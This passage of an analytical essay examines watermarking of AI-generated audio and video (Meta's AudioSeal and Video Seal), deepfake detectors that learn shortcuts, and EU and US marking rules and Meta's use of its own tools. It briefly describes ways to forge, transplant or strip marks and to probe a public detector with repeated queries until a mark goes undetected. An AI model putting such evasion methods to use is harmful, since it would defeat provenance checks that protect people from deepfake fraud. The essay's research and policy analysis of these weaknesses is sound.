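Their remedy is a detector that checks whether the mark belongs to the image. Developers could train it to reject marks taken from other images. But the detector must still accept a genuine mark after someone has cropped or recoloured the picture, and if it is too strict, it will lose the robustness that Video Seal's training was meant to provide. The transplanted marks in the Cork study suggest that AudioSeal needs a similar check.

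A forged watermark can also contradict a file's content credentials, which are signed metadata about how the file was made and edited, stored under a standard called C2PA. For example, a real photograph might have valid credentials from a camera and a forged watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Someone with the complete file could give more weight to the credentials, because a forger can't produce a valid signature without the signing key. But metadata is easy to lose when people copy or convert a file, and anyone who received the photograph without its credentials would find only the forged watermark.

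### Deepfake detectors that learn the wrong lesson

Watermarks can also interfere with passive detection. In 2026, Müller and Debus found that deepfake detectors trained on watermarked fakes learn to detect the watermark. If every fake in the training data carries a mark and no genuine clip does, the detector can classify every training clip by the mark alone, without learning what synthetic speech sounds like. The passive classifier in the AudioSeal paper probably took a similar shortcut by detecting the vocoder.

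Such a detector passes a fake once someone has stripped the mark, which is when a platform most needs a second method. It also flags genuine speech that carries a mark, whether a forger added it or the speaker used a tool that marks all its output. A developer could remove the shortcut by adding the same watermark to some of the genuine training clips, so that the mark no longer indicated that a clip was fake.

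## The laws the authors cited and Meta's own use of watermarks, 2023 to 2026

Elsahar and his co-authors also cited governments in support of watermarking, in stronger terms with each paper. But when the last of these papers appeared in October 2025, neither the EU nor the US federal government had a rule in force requiring AI companies to watermark anything.

### What the papers claimed

The AudioSeal paper has the mildest wording. San Roman and colleagues wrote that governments were implementing measures for transparency and traceability, "including forensics and watermarking", and cited China, the EU and the United States. Their American source is *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a White House document from July 2023, not President Biden's executive order on AI, which came three months later.

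The July document, one of the paper's three examples of government action, sets out voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Meta. They promised to develop provenance systems, watermarks or both for AI-generated audio and visual content. The mark would identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user. The promise applied only to new systems more powerful than the leading ones of the time, and it excluded voices that listeners would readily recognise as artificial, such as the default voices of AI assistants.

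The authors consulted the EU's AI Act in August 2023, when it was still a draft. China, however, had issued binding rules in July 2023 that required companies to label generated images and video. Since September 2025, it has required visible labels and a mark in the file's metadata. It encourages watermarks but doesn't require them.

In December 2024, Fernandez and colleagues wrote in the Video Seal paper that regulators were "pushing" AI companies to embed watermarks to make detection and attribution easier. The AI Act was already law, but its marking duty would not apply for another 20 months. That duty requires only that software can tell the content is artificial, so a mark doesn't have to identify the model or the customer.

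Video Seal also said that regulators were encouraging hardware makers to mark real footage inside the device, and cited California's legislature. This was premature, since a 2024 bill to this effect failed and California didn't adopt a rule for cameras and phones until October 2025, which takes effect in 2028.

The strongest wording is in the October 2025 paper on watermark forgery, where Souček and colleagues wrote that the AI Act and the US executive order "now explicitly call for watermarking mechanisms". The claim about the US was out of date, because President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

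The order hadn't required companies to watermark anything even while it was in force, though those that trained the most powerful models had to report on their safety tests and security. It directed the Commerce Department to report on ways of labelling and detecting synthetic content, including watermarks, and then to write guidance. The White House budget office was to follow with guidance for federal agencies on labelling and authenticating their own content.

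The claim about European law is closer to the truth. The authors could fairly have written that the Act requires marking and names watermarks as one way to do it. Article 50(2), the binding provision, doesn't mention watermarks. They appear in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. The recital lists them as a possible technique alongside metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints.

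### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the European market, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way that software can read, so that people can find out that AI made or altered the content. A visible caption alone would not be enough. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt, so removing background noise from the finance director's genuine voicemail would probably not require a mark.

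The marking also has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. A company therefore doesn't break the law just because someone removes its watermark, but it is more likely to be in breach if a more robust one was available at a reasonable price. This gives robustness research some legal weight, because once someone demonstrates a watermark that survives a pitch change, other companies will find it harder to argue that none can.

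The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted by the European Union in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). For large companies the higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

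### Metadata and a watermark

The Act lets companies choose a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, normally requires companies that sign it to give AI-generated audio, images and video both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, since it can't carry metadata, and very short text needs neither.

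IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's criteria for metadata. C2PA is the standard behind content credentials. Combining watermarks with signed metadata makes sense because a watermark may survive copying that strips the metadata, while a signature is harder to forge than a watermark.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, while companies that choose other measures must show that those are adequate, and authorities in different countries will assess them separately. Signatories may also switch to another technique, even a single one, if they can prove that it works at least as well. The code comes close to the watermarking requirement that Souček and colleagues described, but it appeared eight months after their paper and still allows companies to avoid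 watermarking.

The drafters also agreed with Elsahar and his colleagues about passive detection, which the code calls forensic detection. They judged it too immature to meet the Act's requirements and made it an optional backup for content whose marks have been stripped.

Their list of edits that marking should withstand includes pitch shifting, time stretching, and playing a recording aloud and recording it again. AudioSeal did badly on all three in the outside tests. Metadata wouldn't survive re-recording, because the new file would start without any.

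A company using AudioSeal wouldn't necessarily break the code, which requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art, and sets no maximum error rate. Since no system passed Wen and colleagues' pitch test, a company could argue that nobody yet knows how to make a watermark that does. A stricter rule might have been impossible to meet, but this one may let companies comply with watermarks that ordinary audio software can erase.

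Signatories must also assess attacks that copy a mark from one item to another, the method Souček and colleagues used to forge Video Seal's watermark. They promise not to market or promote tools meant to circumvent marks. This could be awkward for Meta's researchers, who published their attack code, which can remove watermarks as well as forge them. Free research code probably doesn't count as a product on the market, but a cautious company lawyer might hesitate to approve the next release.

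### Detectors that anyone can use

The code partly addresses Ben Zhao's concern that if the detector were secret, only Meta could check a clip. Signatories must provide a free way to detect their marks, open to the general public wherever the public may encounter the content. They can run it as an online service, so people can submit recordings while the detector's weights stay private.

A journalist with a suspicious recording could also ask for a digitally signed result containing a timestamp and a hash (a short code calculated from the file). If the recording concerned Meta, the company could not later deny having given that result. The journalist would still have to trust that the result was right.

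A public service also helps attackers in a way that the AudioSeal paper did not test. Someone could submit a marked clip, see the result, and keep making small changes until the detector no longer found the mark. Giving only a yes or no, without a score, would slow this down.

The code encourages limits on how often people can query a detector, but it requires free access, with no cap on requests, for journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. An attacker who obtained one of their accounts could keep querying the detector for a long time, unless the company noticed the pattern and closed the account.

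By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to search across companies. They could build a shared detector, route queries to the right company, or add a publicly readable signal that shows which detector to use. That signal would let the journalist run one detector instead of 20 and avoid most of the extra false alarms. But it is presumably easier to find and remove than a secret watermark, so its absence would not prove that the recording was genuine.

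### Who still escapes the duty

The objection that marking is voluntary no longer holds for commercial services in the EU. ElevenLabs, which banned an account over the fake Biden call, was not on the list of signatories that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November, but Article 50(2) applies to its EU services whether it signs or not. The Act would not have required a mark on a call made in America for American voters, although a company may find it simpler to mark everything than to sort its customers by location.

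The rules are much harder to apply to people who run their own models. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission's final guidelines keep open-source AI systems under Article 50 but treat components, such as a model on its own, separately. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says that general-purpose models fall outside the article and that their makers are only encouraged to build in marking. A developer can therefore publish a voice model that adds no watermark. A company that turns it into a product for the European market must add a watermark, but a fraudster who downloads the model won't add one.

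WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, told the drafters of the code that it needed stronger requirements for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The final version still only encourages model developers to watermark at the model level. Rebuffi and colleagues' method would be one way to do this for images.

The rules leave a larger gap in detection. Article 50(2) makes the company behind an AI tool responsible for marking its output, but does not require social networks to look for the mark. The code encourages platforms to preserve metadata and encourages AI companies to help make detectors available on platforms, but requires neither. Yet the AudioSeal authors' case depends on platforms finding AI speech before it spreads.

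In the invented scam-call example, if half of the calls were marked and one in ten were checked, a flawless detector would catch 5 percent of scams. If the law raised the marked share to 80 percent, the detector would catch 8 percent. Keeping the marked share at half but checking every second call would catch 25 percent, but carriers would have to analyse an enormous number of private conversations.

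### What Meta did with its own tools

Meta signed the code's section for providers. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that Meta had refused a year earlier to sign a separate EU code on general-purpose models, which the company considered legally uncertain and broader than the Act.

In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, presented the signature as a continuation of the labelling policy Meta announced in February 2024. He also warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and add regulatory complexity for companies. His concern about labels is reasonable, but it applies more to visible notices than to watermarks, which people don't see unless a platform chooses to reveal them.

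In December 2023, Meta launched a public research demo of Audiobox, a model that generates speech and sound effects, and automatically watermarked the audio people made with it. Six months later, when Meta released AudioSeal, MIT Technology Review reported that the company had no plans to apply the new watermark to AI-generated audio from its tools.

The demo is consistent with the 2024 statement, since it showed that Meta would mark the output of one research project, while the statement was about whether Meta would use AudioSeal across its tools. The lack of a plan to do so did not necessarily break the White House commitment, which allowed other kinds of provenance and covered only certain new systems. But it made the argument less persuasive as advice to the industry, because Elsahar was recommending AudioSeal against scams and misinformation while his own employer had not decided to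 use it across its tools.

In 2025, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ruled on a case about an alleged recording of politicians in Iraqi Kurdistan discussing election rigging. It urged Meta to invest in identifying and labelling manipulated audio and video at scale. At the time, Meta could automatically identify and label only still images.

In November 2025, *Video Invisible Watermarking at Scale* described how Meta's engineers had made it practical to watermark large numbers of videos by using ordinary processors rather than graphics chips. Their purposes included detecting AI-generated videos and establishing who had posted a video first. The second purpose requires marking real footage too, so a platform can't assume that every watermarked video is AI-generated, and the watermark's message has to show what the mark means.

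In 2026, Meta adopted a mark called Content Seal for images from Muse, its AI system. Reinisch also mentions a research demo of a tool that helps people check whether Meta AI made an image. The tool covers only images, but the code requires detection for every kind of content a signatory's systems generate, including speech, which Elsahar and his colleagues started with.
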